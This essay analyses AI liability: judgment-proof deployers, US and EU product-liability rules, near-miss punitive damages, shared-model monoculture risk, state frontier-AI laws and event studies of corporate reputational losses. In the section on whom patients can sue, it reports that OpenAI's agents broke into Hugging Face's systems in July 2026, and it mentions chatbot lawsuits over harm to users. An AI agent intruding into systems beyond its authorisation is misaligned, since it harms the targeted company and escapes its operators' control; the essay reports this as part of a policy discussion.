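California made shareholders proportionally liable for their companies' debts until 1931, and companies there still raised money, so the idea is workable in principle. But financial markets were much less sophisticated then. Venture capital funds may also own a large share of a young AI company's stock. The investors in those funds have limited liability too, so a patient who won a judgment against a fund could collect only from the fund's own assets. No American state has adopted the proposal.

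In *The Death of Liability* (1996), LoPucki argued that the problem extends beyond shareholders, because a company can do business without owning much that a victim could take. It can pledge its assets to lenders, or keep them in one company and run the dangerous business through another. The dosing company's owners could put the software in one company and have it charge a fee to a second company, which deals with the clinics and keeps $200,000 in the bank. With only that $200,000 to lose, the second company would save $8,000 a year by testing the system. LoPucki expected computers to make such arrangements cheaper and more common, until liability stopped working as a threat.

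White replied in *Corporate Judgment Proofing* (1998) that large companies were not doing this, since he did not find public companies' accounts showing secured debt used to put assets beyond victims' reach. That is good evidence against the general claim that liability was dying, and it fits the experience of companies like Volkswagen and Boeing, which paid out billions. It is weaker evidence about small private firms, which do not publish their accounts. Public companies also usually report the assets of a parent and its subsidiaries together, so their accounts do not show whether the subsidiary with the dangerous business could pay for an accident. The $200,000 company may also have trouble in practice, because clinics may refuse to sign with a company that obviously could not compensate them, and a judge may disregard the arrangement.

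### Whom an injured patient can sue

The dosing company's lack of assets matters less if its victims can also sue a richer company, such as the one that supplied the AI model. American law makes this possible but far from guaranteed.

By default, negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people they foreseeably put at risk. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this duty already applies to developers of the most capable models, even without a contract with the victim. It also applies to deployers. A patient could sue the clinic for following absurd advice, the dosing company for skipping its tests, and the model provider for releasing a model with a dangerous fault it should have found. But the patient must show that each was careless and that its carelessness led to the injury. If the provider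 took reasonable care, it owes the patient nothing in negligence, even if the dosing company is bankrupt. If both were careless, the provider may have to cover the dosing company's share of the damages, but many states have restricted or abolished that rule.

Proving this can be hard. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved. Judges also disagree about when a developer should have foreseen that others would misuse its model.

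Some legal theories do not require proof of carelessness. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a city, but van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are reluctant to add to the list. Product liability can also apply if an AI system counts as a product. In 2024 software usually did not count unless it was part of a physical object, but that has begun to change. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to go ahead against Character.AI over its chatbot app, and Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported that the company had since settled. Courts had also refused to let chatbot companies use Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

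A patient who persuades a court that AI is a product may gain less than it seems, because American courts often judge faulty designs, as opposed to manufacturing errors in individual items, by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes that test as closer to negligence than to strict liability. The American Law Institute, which recommended the test in an influential 1998 guide for judges, is now working on *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* and scheduled a meeting on a draft for June 2026.

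So far the best-known defendants have been companies that both built the model and ran the product. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced three new suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The deployer in these cases is also the rich developer, so they do not show what happens when the deployer is a separate, poor company.

Members of Congress have proposed to settle it by statute. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senator Josh Hawley summarized what the law should be as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their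 models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would class the most advanced models as products and let courts hold several companies in the supply chain responsible for a victim's entire loss. This last provision would help the dosing company's patients most, since they could collect from the provider what the dosing company could not pay.

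### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were careful, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024).

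The dosing company counts as a manufacturer because it sells the service under its own name, and it is liable even if the fault was in the model it rented. The model provider is liable too, as the maker of a defective component, unless it can show that the fault came from the dosing company's design or instructions. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. A company that substantially modifies someone else's AI product and then sells it or puts it into service also becomes a manufacturer.

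A clinic that only uses the dosing service does not, though patients can still sue it under their own country's ordinary rules, which usually require proof of fault. The directive therefore treats deployers differently depending on whether they sell an AI product or only use one.

The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that the patient would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, the court must presume it once the patient shows that it is likely. The company can rebut the presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove that defense. The defense could become important for AI models, because their developers do not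 fully understand how they work.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for business use, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses this limit for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. PocketOS could not have used the directive to claim compensation for its deleted database, and a job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejected could not use it to recover lost wages.

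The directive also does not solve Shavell's problem, because it does not require manufacturers to hold a minimum of assets or to insure themselves. If every liable company is insolvent or has disappeared, member states "may" use or create compensation schemes for the victims, but need not. A patient is much better protected if there is a solvent model provider to sue, and there may not be one. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so if a dosing company built on such a model, it would be the only manufacturer the patient could sue.

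The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the previous law. Every member state has to write the rules into its own law, and several were late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on December 4 that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament. Until a country adopts the directive, victims there generally cannot enforce it against a private company, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

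A companion law would have helped people who sue over AI under ordinary fault rules, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new one and the center-right opposed it.

### Damages for near misses

Even the richest developer could cause more harm than it could pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude from this that tort law cannot give companies enough reason to prevent the largest disasters, and that it should support regulation rather than replace it. Weil (2024) is more hopeful in *The limits of liability*, and thinks liability should be "the centerpiece of our AI governance regime". Weil would charge companies in advance for disasters whose damages could not be collected, by adding punitive damages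 when they cause smaller, related accidents.

In the dosing company's case, a disaster would leave $90 million in damages that no court could collect. Suppose there are, on average, ten near misses for every disaster, and in each one the same kind of fault puts a single patient in the hospital and does $100,000 of harm. A court could add a tenth of the $90 million, or $9 million, to the damages for each near miss. Without tests, the company would have a near miss about every two years and pay an average of $4.5 million a year in punitive damages. If the tests reduced near misses by the same proportion as disasters, it would pay $0.9 million a year. Testing would then save the company an average of $3.6 million a year in punitive damages and $0.4 million of its own assets. The total of $4 million is the same amount the tests save society.

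American law does not currently allow this. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behavior, and they have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not occur. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the award in the example is ninety times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the case. Weil accepts that such damages are more likely to come through legislation.

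The calculation also depends on the ratio of near misses to disasters, which nobody knows. If there are 100 near misses for every disaster, the right award is $900,000, and if there are two, it is $45 million. A jury would have to choose between experts who disagree about the risk of something that has never happened. A company might also find it cheaper to prevent the near misses than the disaster. For example, a filter that caught errors affecting one patient at a time could save the dosing company millions in punitive damages but do nothing about a fault that hit every clinic at once. Weil recognizes this problem and would tie the damages to how closely the small accident and the disaster are related, so that a company gains most from precautions that prevent both. Large awards would also give companies a stronger reason to hide near misses, and van der Merwe and colleagues already worry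 that ordinary negligence law discourages developers from investigating and recording risks.

Weil acknowledges that the proposal would fail in some cases. Some disasters may come without a smaller accident first, which leaves a court no earlier case in which to award the damages. A foreign developer may have no assets in the country where it hurt people. Governments are often immune from suit, and their officials respond more to politics than to damages.

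Near-miss damages would also work better against a large model provider than against a small deployer. The dosing company could pay one $9 million award, but it would then have about $900,000 left and even less reason to test its system than before.

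## The case that single-firm failure is no safeguard when firms share a model

If the dosing company fails on its own, other people can limit the damage. Clinics switch to a rival, the rival may buy the software or hire the engineers, and the rest of the industry learns what went wrong. The third position is that this depends on firms failing one at a time. Suppose most dosing services rent the same AI model, and after an update it starts to misread a common abbreviation in patients' records. The rivals that use the model now give the same bad advice, so switching to one of them doesn't help the clinics.

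Someone can hold this position and still believe that markets punish carelessness. But even a fairly careful deployer may fail because of a fault in a model it did not build, and competitors failing in the same week have no time to learn from its failure.

### Monoculture in software

A monoculture is a field or region planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to Microsoft, whose Windows system then made up 94% of consumer operating system sales in the United States. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, had spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. A trade association that had warned about Microsoft's dominance for years published the report, though it said the seven security experts who wrote it had reached their conclusions independently.

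Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversification. A hospital with a second server is safe if the first one breaks down. But if both run the same software, a worm that can attack one can attack the other, so the hospital needs a different kind of server. Similarly, a clinic that pays for a backup dosing service gains little if the backup rents the same model as the main service. A market with fifty small deployers that share a model may be no safer than a market with one large deployer.

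They accepted that "some failure is essential" in a market economy, and wanted governments to intervene only where society could not tolerate it. Geer lost his job as a consulting firm's chief technology officer after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Three years later, Microsoft announced that it would scramble parts of Windows Vista's code to make the system more resistant to worms. A dominant supplier can therefore add some diversity to its product while remaining dominant.

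The comparison with AI is imperfect. A worm has to spread, while a faulty model is already inside every product built on it. But deployers give the same model different instructions, data and checks, so a fault that ruins one deployer may never affect another.

### Two models of algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether a shared algorithm could do harm even without an unusual event such as a worm attack. In their model, two companies each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each company can rank the candidates using its own recruiters or an algorithm that is available to both companies and more accurate than either's recruiters. The companies hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

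Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under conditions that several standard models of ranking satisfy, both companies may rationally choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if both used their recruiters. If the company that hires second uses the same list as the first, it gets that list's second choice, and nobody notices if the algorithm has overrated that person. Its own recruiters would judge the candidates independently and might spot a strong one whom the algorithm ranked last. An algorithm only slightly more accurate than the recruiters does not make up for losing this second opinion, but a much more accurate one does.

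The effect is often small. In one of their examples, the companies' hires are worth about 4% less. In another, with three companies and candidates rated from 0 to 1, each company's average hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They also constructed cases with severe losses, and noted that under one common model of ranking there is no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

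No firm goes bankrupt in these models, so they are weak evidence about disasters, but they do imply that competition can keep firms on a shared system. A company that went back to its own recruiters while its rival kept the algorithm would do worse, so neither has a reason to drop it. The market selection Alchian described would spread the algorithm through the industry even when everyone would be better off without it.

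Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people whom the systems judge. They defined outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker, and measured it as

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates)

Suppose three employers' hiring systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, one applicant in a thousand will be wrongly rejected by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and H is 1. If all three use the same system, they will wrongly reject the same hundred applicants in a thousand, and H is 100. Each employer sees a 10% error rate in both cases, so it cannot detect the problem from its own results, and neither can a customer who compares the systems by accuracy.

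Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing causes this by training sets of small models on census and loan records. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source, although the two groups had nearly identical error rates.

Their results for foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. Contrary to their expectations, image classifiers trained from scratch failed the same people more often than classifiers built on a shared foundation model. They suspected that the classifiers trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one small set of photographs. Retraining the whole foundation model for each task led to fewer shared failures than leaving it unchanged and training only a simple classifier on top. The models were tiny by current standards,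 and one task was to spot earrings on celebrities, so the results are a poor guide to how dosing services would fail. But they are evidence against assuming that companies that rent the same model will always make the same mistakes.

### A thousand adopters

Suppose a thousand companies use AI systems, and each has a 1% chance every year of a fault that costs $10 million. If the faults are independent, about ten companies have one in an average year, and together they lose $100 million. The total does not vary much, because between 4 and 16 companies have a fault in about 96% of years, and more than 25 do in only about one year in 60,000.

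Now suppose that all thousand companies rent the same model and the fault is in the model. In 99 years out of 100, nothing happens. In the other year, every company loses $10 million, for a total of $10 billion. The average loss is still $100 million a year.

| | Chance of a year without losses | Chance of losing $1 billion or more | Chance of losing $10 billion | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
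| Independent faults | under 0.01% | almost zero | almost zero | $100 million |
| Ten models, each used by 100 companies | 90.4% | 9.6% | almost zero | $100 million |
| One model | 99% | 1% | 1% | $100 million |

In the middle row, using ten models instead of one makes a billion-dollar year almost ten times as likely but practically eliminates years in which every firm fails.

An industry can absorb independent losses. Each company could pay $100,000 a year into a common fund, which with a modest reserve would cover everybody. The customers of ten failed companies would add about 1% to the business of the other 990. Courts would hear a few cases at a time, and after a decade the industry would have about a hundred failures to study. If the companies shared a fault, they would all fail together. The fund would need a hundred years of payments to cover the loss, but the failure might come in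 the third year, which is why insurers fear this kind of event. No healthy competitor would be left to take over the customers. The industry would also have had little warning, because it has a 90% chance of getting through any ten years without a loss (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), and the model would look safe during those years.

The example assumes that the shared model is as risky as the separate ones, which may overstate its risk. A provider with a thousand business customers can afford more testing than any of them could alone. If its tests cut the yearly chance of a fault to 0.1%, the average yearly loss would fall to $10 million, although a year with a fault would still cost $10 billion. The choice between the two arrangements then depends on how much worse it is to lose $10 billion at once than to lose it $10 million at a time. Supporters of the third position think it is far worse, because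 the people who would normally compensate victims and replace failed firms could not keep up.

### Why firms might want to fail together

When a single bank fails, a healthy bank can buy it, but when many fail at once, too few healthy banks are left to buy them, and the government may prefer a rescue to closing them all. Acharya and Yorulmazer modeled this choice in *Too many to fail* (2007). A regulator would like to promise never to rescue anyone, but banks know that it would break the promise in a crisis. They therefore have a reason to take the same risks, so that if they fail, they fail together. The incentive is stronger for small banks, which can hope for a rescue only if many banks fail together, than for very large banks, which may expect a rescue even if they fail alone.

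Suppose the owners of the dosing company, which is worth $10 million, are choosing between a popular AI model and an obscure one. Each has a 1% yearly chance of a ruinous fault. With the obscure model, the company would fail alone, and the owners' average loss is $100,000 a year. With the popular one, it would fail along with its competitors, and the owners expect the government to save $6 million of their $10 million, so their average loss is $40,000 a year. They would choose the popular model even if it cost up to $60,000 a year more. They would also turn down a $70,000 test that removed the year's risk, which they would have bought if they expected no help. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

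Banks are a special case because people's savings and payments depend on them. No government is likely to bail out a thousand makers of hiring software, though it might rescue companies that hospitals could not do without. But governments can also help firms through leniency, which costs less than a bailout. When American banks stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver in 1857, a New York court held that a general suspension of payments did not by itself prove fraud. A legislature facing a thousand bankrupt deployers might limit the damages they owed, which would leave victims to bear more of their losses.

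A companion paper, Acharya and Yorulmazer's *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (2007), found a less harmful way for a government to step in. If the government helps surviving banks buy the failed ones, surviving a crisis becomes profitable, which gives banks a reason to differ from one another. The equivalent for AI would be to help deployers that used a different model take over the customers of those that failed.

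### Rules that apply before the harm

People who hold the third position usually want regulators to act before an accident, since they do not expect courts and competitors to cope afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets them choose their own precautions. The case for regulation is stronger if companies could not pay for the harm they might do, or if their victims might never sue. The fourth consideration is the administrative cost of each system. Shavell concluded that existing practice was broadly sensible in using lawsuits for ordinary accidents and regulation for major hazards to health and the environment.

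Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put most of this into mathematics. Using the same letters as before, and with q for the chance that victims sue, a company that is liable for accidents minimizes

x + p(x) · q · min(A, H)

The dosing company's $25 million asset threshold for testing under strict liability is based on the assumption that patients always sue. If they sue only half the time, the threshold doubles to $50 million.

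A regulator can order the tests whatever the company owns. But in Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it must set one standard for all of them. Suppose that half the dosing companies advise on blood thinners, where a serious fault would do $100 million of harm, and half advise on skin creams, where it would do $10 million. The tests again cut the yearly chance of a fault from 5% to 1%, so each year they prevent an average of $4 million of harm at each blood-thinner company and $0.4 million at each skin-cream company. The regulator requires every company to test, because the average benefit of $2.2 million exceeds the $1 million cost. Society gains $3 million a year at each blood-thinner company and loses $0.6 million at each skin-cream company, for an average gain of $1.2 million per company.

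Liability would do better if every company had $100 million in assets and victims always sued. Only the blood-thinner companies would test, and the average gain would be $1.5 million. If every company had $10 million, none would test and society would gain nothing. Shavell found that combining liability with regulation is often best. The regulatory standard can then be lower than regulation alone would need, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. For companies with very few assets, adding liability to regulation makes no difference.

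Shavell's model does not include shared faults. Such faults would strengthen the case for regulation wherever a thousand simultaneous claims exceed what the responsible companies can pay. The claims will not always exceed that amount, since the largest model providers could pay $10 billion if a court held them responsible.

Kolt (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that AI needs this kind of advance regulation. A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt thinks market forces are unlikely to deal with such risks, because harm spread thinly across society does not fall on the organizations that build AI systems. A chatbot that slightly misleads a hundred million people may give none of them a reason to sue. Kolt wants governments to prepare for AI disasters as they should for pandemics and financial crises. But officials cannot easily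 write a specific rule for an event nobody has predicted.

Recent American state laws partly avoid this problem by making developers describe the risks themselves. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires companies that train the most capable models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

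Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which takes effect on the same day as New York's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws to require yearly audits by independent third parties, starting in 2028. It also requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer would have trouble avoiding all three.

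A company owes these duties before anyone is hurt, and it cannot escape them by keeping its assets elsewhere. They also apply to the model provider, where a shared fault would begin. But they do not cover businesses that only rent a model, such as the dosing company. California's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving something like a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Ordinary bad dosing advice would probably not qualify, however many clinics received it. The penalties are modest too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2%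 of the yearly revenue of any company the audit rule covers.

### What regulators do not know, and what sharing can fix

Defenders of markets reply that regulators know less than the companies they regulate, as the skin-cream companies' wasted tests illustrate. A regulator can also create a monoculture by requiring every developer to pass the same test, because a fault that the test misses may be present in every model. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, found that regulation can still improve matters in some circumstances when both regulators and courts make mistakes.

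Regulation may also cost more to enforce than liability. Shavell (2012) pointed out that under a negligence rule, courts examine a company's precautions only after someone has been hurt, while regulators must inspect companies that may never hurt anyone. With a thousand independent adopters, there could be a thousand inspections a year but only about ten lawsuits. A shared model weakens this objection, because one thorough inspection of the provider covers a risk that all thousand companies share.

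The better reply is that sharing a model spreads repairs as well as faults. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that an improvement to a shared model benefits everyone who builds on it. A provider that corrects its model can quickly protect many deployers, including those that would never have found the fault themselves.

Sharing a model can also reveal a fault sooner. Suppose a fault injures one patient a week at each company that has it, and people need to see 20 injuries before they recognize the pattern. If faults are independent, each affected company takes 20 weeks to find its own, so with ten such companies a year, 200 patients are hurt annually. If all thousand companies share the fault, the first 20 injuries happen within hours. Even if the provider takes a week to gather the reports and correct the model, the fault hurts 1,000 patients once in a hundred years, an average of ten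 a year. This works only if deployers report injuries to the provider, which they may hesitate to do if the reports could help patients sue them. The fault must also do its damage slowly. If the model gave a fatal dose to patients at every clinic on the same morning, the reports would arrive too late to help them.

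## Whether the careless firm bears the loss: reputation studies and data breaches

If the dosing company injures a patient, it loses money only when clinics leave, a court awards damages or a regulator fines it. Economists have measured how often the responsible firm bears such losses, mostly for older dangers such as car defects, plane crashes, pollution and stolen data.

Their usual tool is the event study, an estimate of what a piece of news cost a firm, made by comparing its share price with what the wider market would predict. For each day they calculate

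abnormal return = R − (α + β · Rm)

where R is the percentage change in the firm's share price and Rm is the change in the market as a whole. The numbers α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market, and researchers estimate them from the preceding months. Take a company worth $1 billion whose shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market (with α at zero). On the day newspapers report that its AI system has hurt people, the market rises 1% and its shares fall 2%. They should have risen 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3.2%, or $32 million. If investors expect $25 million of fines, damages and repairs, the other $7 million is the estimate of lost reputation, meaning the business the company will lose because people trust it less.

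The method measures only the part of a loss that investors didn't expect. If they already thought the bad news had a 10% chance of happening, the share price already reflected a tenth of the loss, and the drop on the day the news breaks shows only the other nine-tenths. The method also works only for companies with publicly traded shares, which rules out most small deployers.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

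Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied recalls of cars and prescription drugs. For 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981, the makers' shares fell by an average of 2.48% over eleven trading days, according to Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*. Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, puts their estimate of the fall at twelve times the direct cost of the recall. A loss that large supports the view that markets discipline careless firms, but competitors' shares fell too, which fits poorly with the expectation that a careless firm's customers will move to its rivals.

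The result has not held up well. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the same recalls, excluding those too close to another recall. The remaining 29 showed an average fall of 0.31%, too small to distinguish from chance. Stephan's own undergraduate thesis covers 201 recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016 and finds no average effect. Stephan suggests that investors now expect recalls and have allowed for them in share prices.

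Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied 91 major recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at in the previous year. Share prices fell, then recovered most of the loss about a week later. The lasting losses were mostly at Chrysler, the weakest of the big manufacturers, and in 1977–78, when the federal safety regulator was enforcing the recall law vigorously. Part of the apparent market discipline may therefore have been investors reacting to the regulator.

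Bromiley and Marcus also asked what a manager would learn from share-price movements after recalls. An engineer who works on a few recalls in a career sees only a few share-price movements, not an average of 91. In an earlier study of companies accused of bribery, fraud and illegal political donations, the share price rose in more than 40% of cases. A manager who saw one of those cases would conclude that investors did not mind. Even a manager who knew the averages would weigh the loss against the chance of exposure. If selling a defective system saves $5 million and exposure would cost $30 million, selling it pays whenever the chance of exposure is below one in six. Bromiley and Marcus made this kind of calculation for a recall of 1.5 million vehicles and concluded that share-price losses do not deter a manufacturer unless enforcement is strict and a recall very likely.

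Market discipline is more likely to work after plane crashes, because they are widely reported and investigators publish the cause. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mitchell and Maloney studied more than 50 crashes of American airliners between the 1960s and 1987. When investigators blamed the airline, usually for pilot error, its shares fell by about 2%. When they blamed something else, the fall was not statistically significant. Higher insurance premiums explained less than half of the 2% loss, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to damage to the airline's reputation. Chalk's *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (1987) found that aircraft makers also lost an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the plane's structure, and that regulation and lawsuits did not explain the whole loss.

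Others read the airline evidence less favorably. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) estimated that a crash cost the airline about 1% of its value on average, far less than the crash's total cost to society. They found little sign that passengers avoided the airline afterwards, at least before the government deregulated fares in 1978. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, accept that airline shares move sharply after accidents, but they think this is because investors hold the shares for short-term trading and that the losses give airlines no direct reason to become safer.

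Still, Mitchell and Maloney's comparison is hard to dismiss, because investors distinguished between careless airlines and unlucky ones. Market discipline depends on that distinction, and the recall studies offer little evidence of it.

Most people hurt by pollution are not the polluter's customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, collected 478 violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. They measured each company's abnormal return over two days around the first press report and compared it with the penalties that followed. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the research, which has the same title, shares fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation and by 1.58% when it reported formal charges.

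Those falls are about as large as the falls after plane crashes, but legal costs seem to explain them. Where Karpoff and colleagues could find the figures, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million and the average cleanup or compliance cost was $93.6 million. Together these legal costs came to 2.26% of the company's market value, more than the 0.62% that its shares had lost. They found no reliable sign of an additional loss from damaged reputation. Shares also fell further when the fine turned out to be larger, whatever kind of damage the company had done. Mirova contrasts this with earlier research on fraud, where more than 90% of the loss came from damaged reputation because the victims were people the firm traded with.

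The likely reason, which Polinsky and Shavell gave for oil spills, is that the victims are not the firm's customers and so cannot take their business elsewhere. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the pollution study with newer data in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*. Share prices fell less than in the original study, and the reputational penalty was again too small to detect.

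The most direct test is a study of firms punished for misconduct by British financial regulators, *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017). On average, the firms lost nearly nine times the penalty in market value, but the losses came entirely from firms that had wronged their own customers or investors. When the misconduct had hurt outsiders, share prices did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

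Flammer (2013) examined press reports on how American companies treated the environment from 1980 to 2009 and found that share prices fell after reports of irresponsible behavior, and that these falls grew over the three decades. This shows that pollution has become more expensive for shareholders. But Flammer, unlike Karpoff and colleagues, did not subtract legal penalties, so the falls may reflect investors' expectations of larger fines or stricter laws rather than concern for the people harmed.

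The evidence is therefore stronger for firms that hurt outsiders, which seem to lose roughly what they pay in legal penalties. Firms that hurt customers sometimes lose much more than that, as with fraud and careless airlines, and sometimes almost nothing, as with most car recalls. Firms are more likely to lose business when customers can go elsewhere, but customers also have to notice the harm and care about it.

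Even a large reputational loss may be too small to make firms prevent enough defects. Jovanovic accepted Jarrell and Peltzman's high estimate of that loss and built a model in which firms must compensate customers fully for every defect and also lose reputation. Reputation came to 8.3% of firms' value in the transport-equipment industry, yet welfare was only 26% of what it could have been, because firms still put too little effort into preventing defects. The model's remedy is a large tax on recalls combined with a production subsidy.

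### What a data breach costs the firm

In a data breach, a firm loses control of personal information, for example because a hacker copies it or an employee leaves a laptop on a train. Breaches are the best-measured case of a digital system harming people outside the firm that runs it. American states began requiring firms to report them in the early 2000s, so researchers have thousands of dated cases.

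Acquisti, Friedman and Telang's *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006), the first broad event study of data breaches, found 79 usable breaches at listed companies between 2000 and early 2006. Only 3 were from 2004, but 51 were from 2005. The paper attributes the increase to a California disclosure law rather than to worse security. Before such laws, many breaches presumably did not harm the firm's reputation because nobody outside the firm knew about them.

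The average company lost 0.41% of its value on the day the breach was announced and 0.58% over two days. After that the loss was no longer statistically significant, and within a week it had disappeared. The median loss on the first day was 0.22%, so a few large losses pulled up the average. Retailers lost 1.57% on average and financial firms lost nothing, perhaps because customers can change shops more easily than banks. The nine breaches that affected more than half a million people cost firms 2.66%.

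One result from Acquisti and colleagues does not fit the pattern from pollution. Breaches of outsiders' data cost firms more on the first day (0.60%) than breaches of customers' data (0.46%). But the first group had only 17 breaches, and whose data it was made no measurable difference once they allowed for other differences between the cases.

ChoicePoint, which sold credit reports, let criminals see the reports of more than 163,000 people, who had never chosen to deal with it. Its shares fell from $46.01 to $37.64 in a few weeks, but a year later they were back at their earlier price. The company paid $15 million in penalties, about a tenth of its 2005 earnings.

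Larger studies mostly find that the typical breach costs the firm little. *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) used a commercial database of about 12,000 incidents, some with figures for the firm's spending on investigation, notices, lawsuits and fines. The typical incident cost less than $200,000, or 0.4% of the firm's yearly revenue. That is about what such a firm spends on computer security in a year, and much less than many businesses lose to theft, fraud and unpaid bills. A few very expensive data breaches raised the average cost of a breach to nearly $6 million. Romanosky thought the low typical cost might explain why firms do not invest more in security.

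*Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) found that data breaches did little financial harm to most companies that disclosed them. It compared companies that disclosed breaches between 2005 and 2018, covering more than 800 disclosures, with similar companies that had not. Shares fell by less than 0.3% on average, and the gap between the two groups closed within days except in a few catastrophic cases. The companies with breaches did not go on to report lower profits or pay higher audit fees.

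Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) disagree in part. In *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, they studied only deliberate attacks by outsiders, excluding lost laptops and employees' mistakes. When attackers took customers' financial information, shares fell by about 1%, a loss much larger than the firm's direct costs. Sales grew more slowly afterwards at large firms and retailers, boards cut chief executives' bonuses, and firms took risk management more seriously. Shareholders had no measurable loss when attackers took no financial information.

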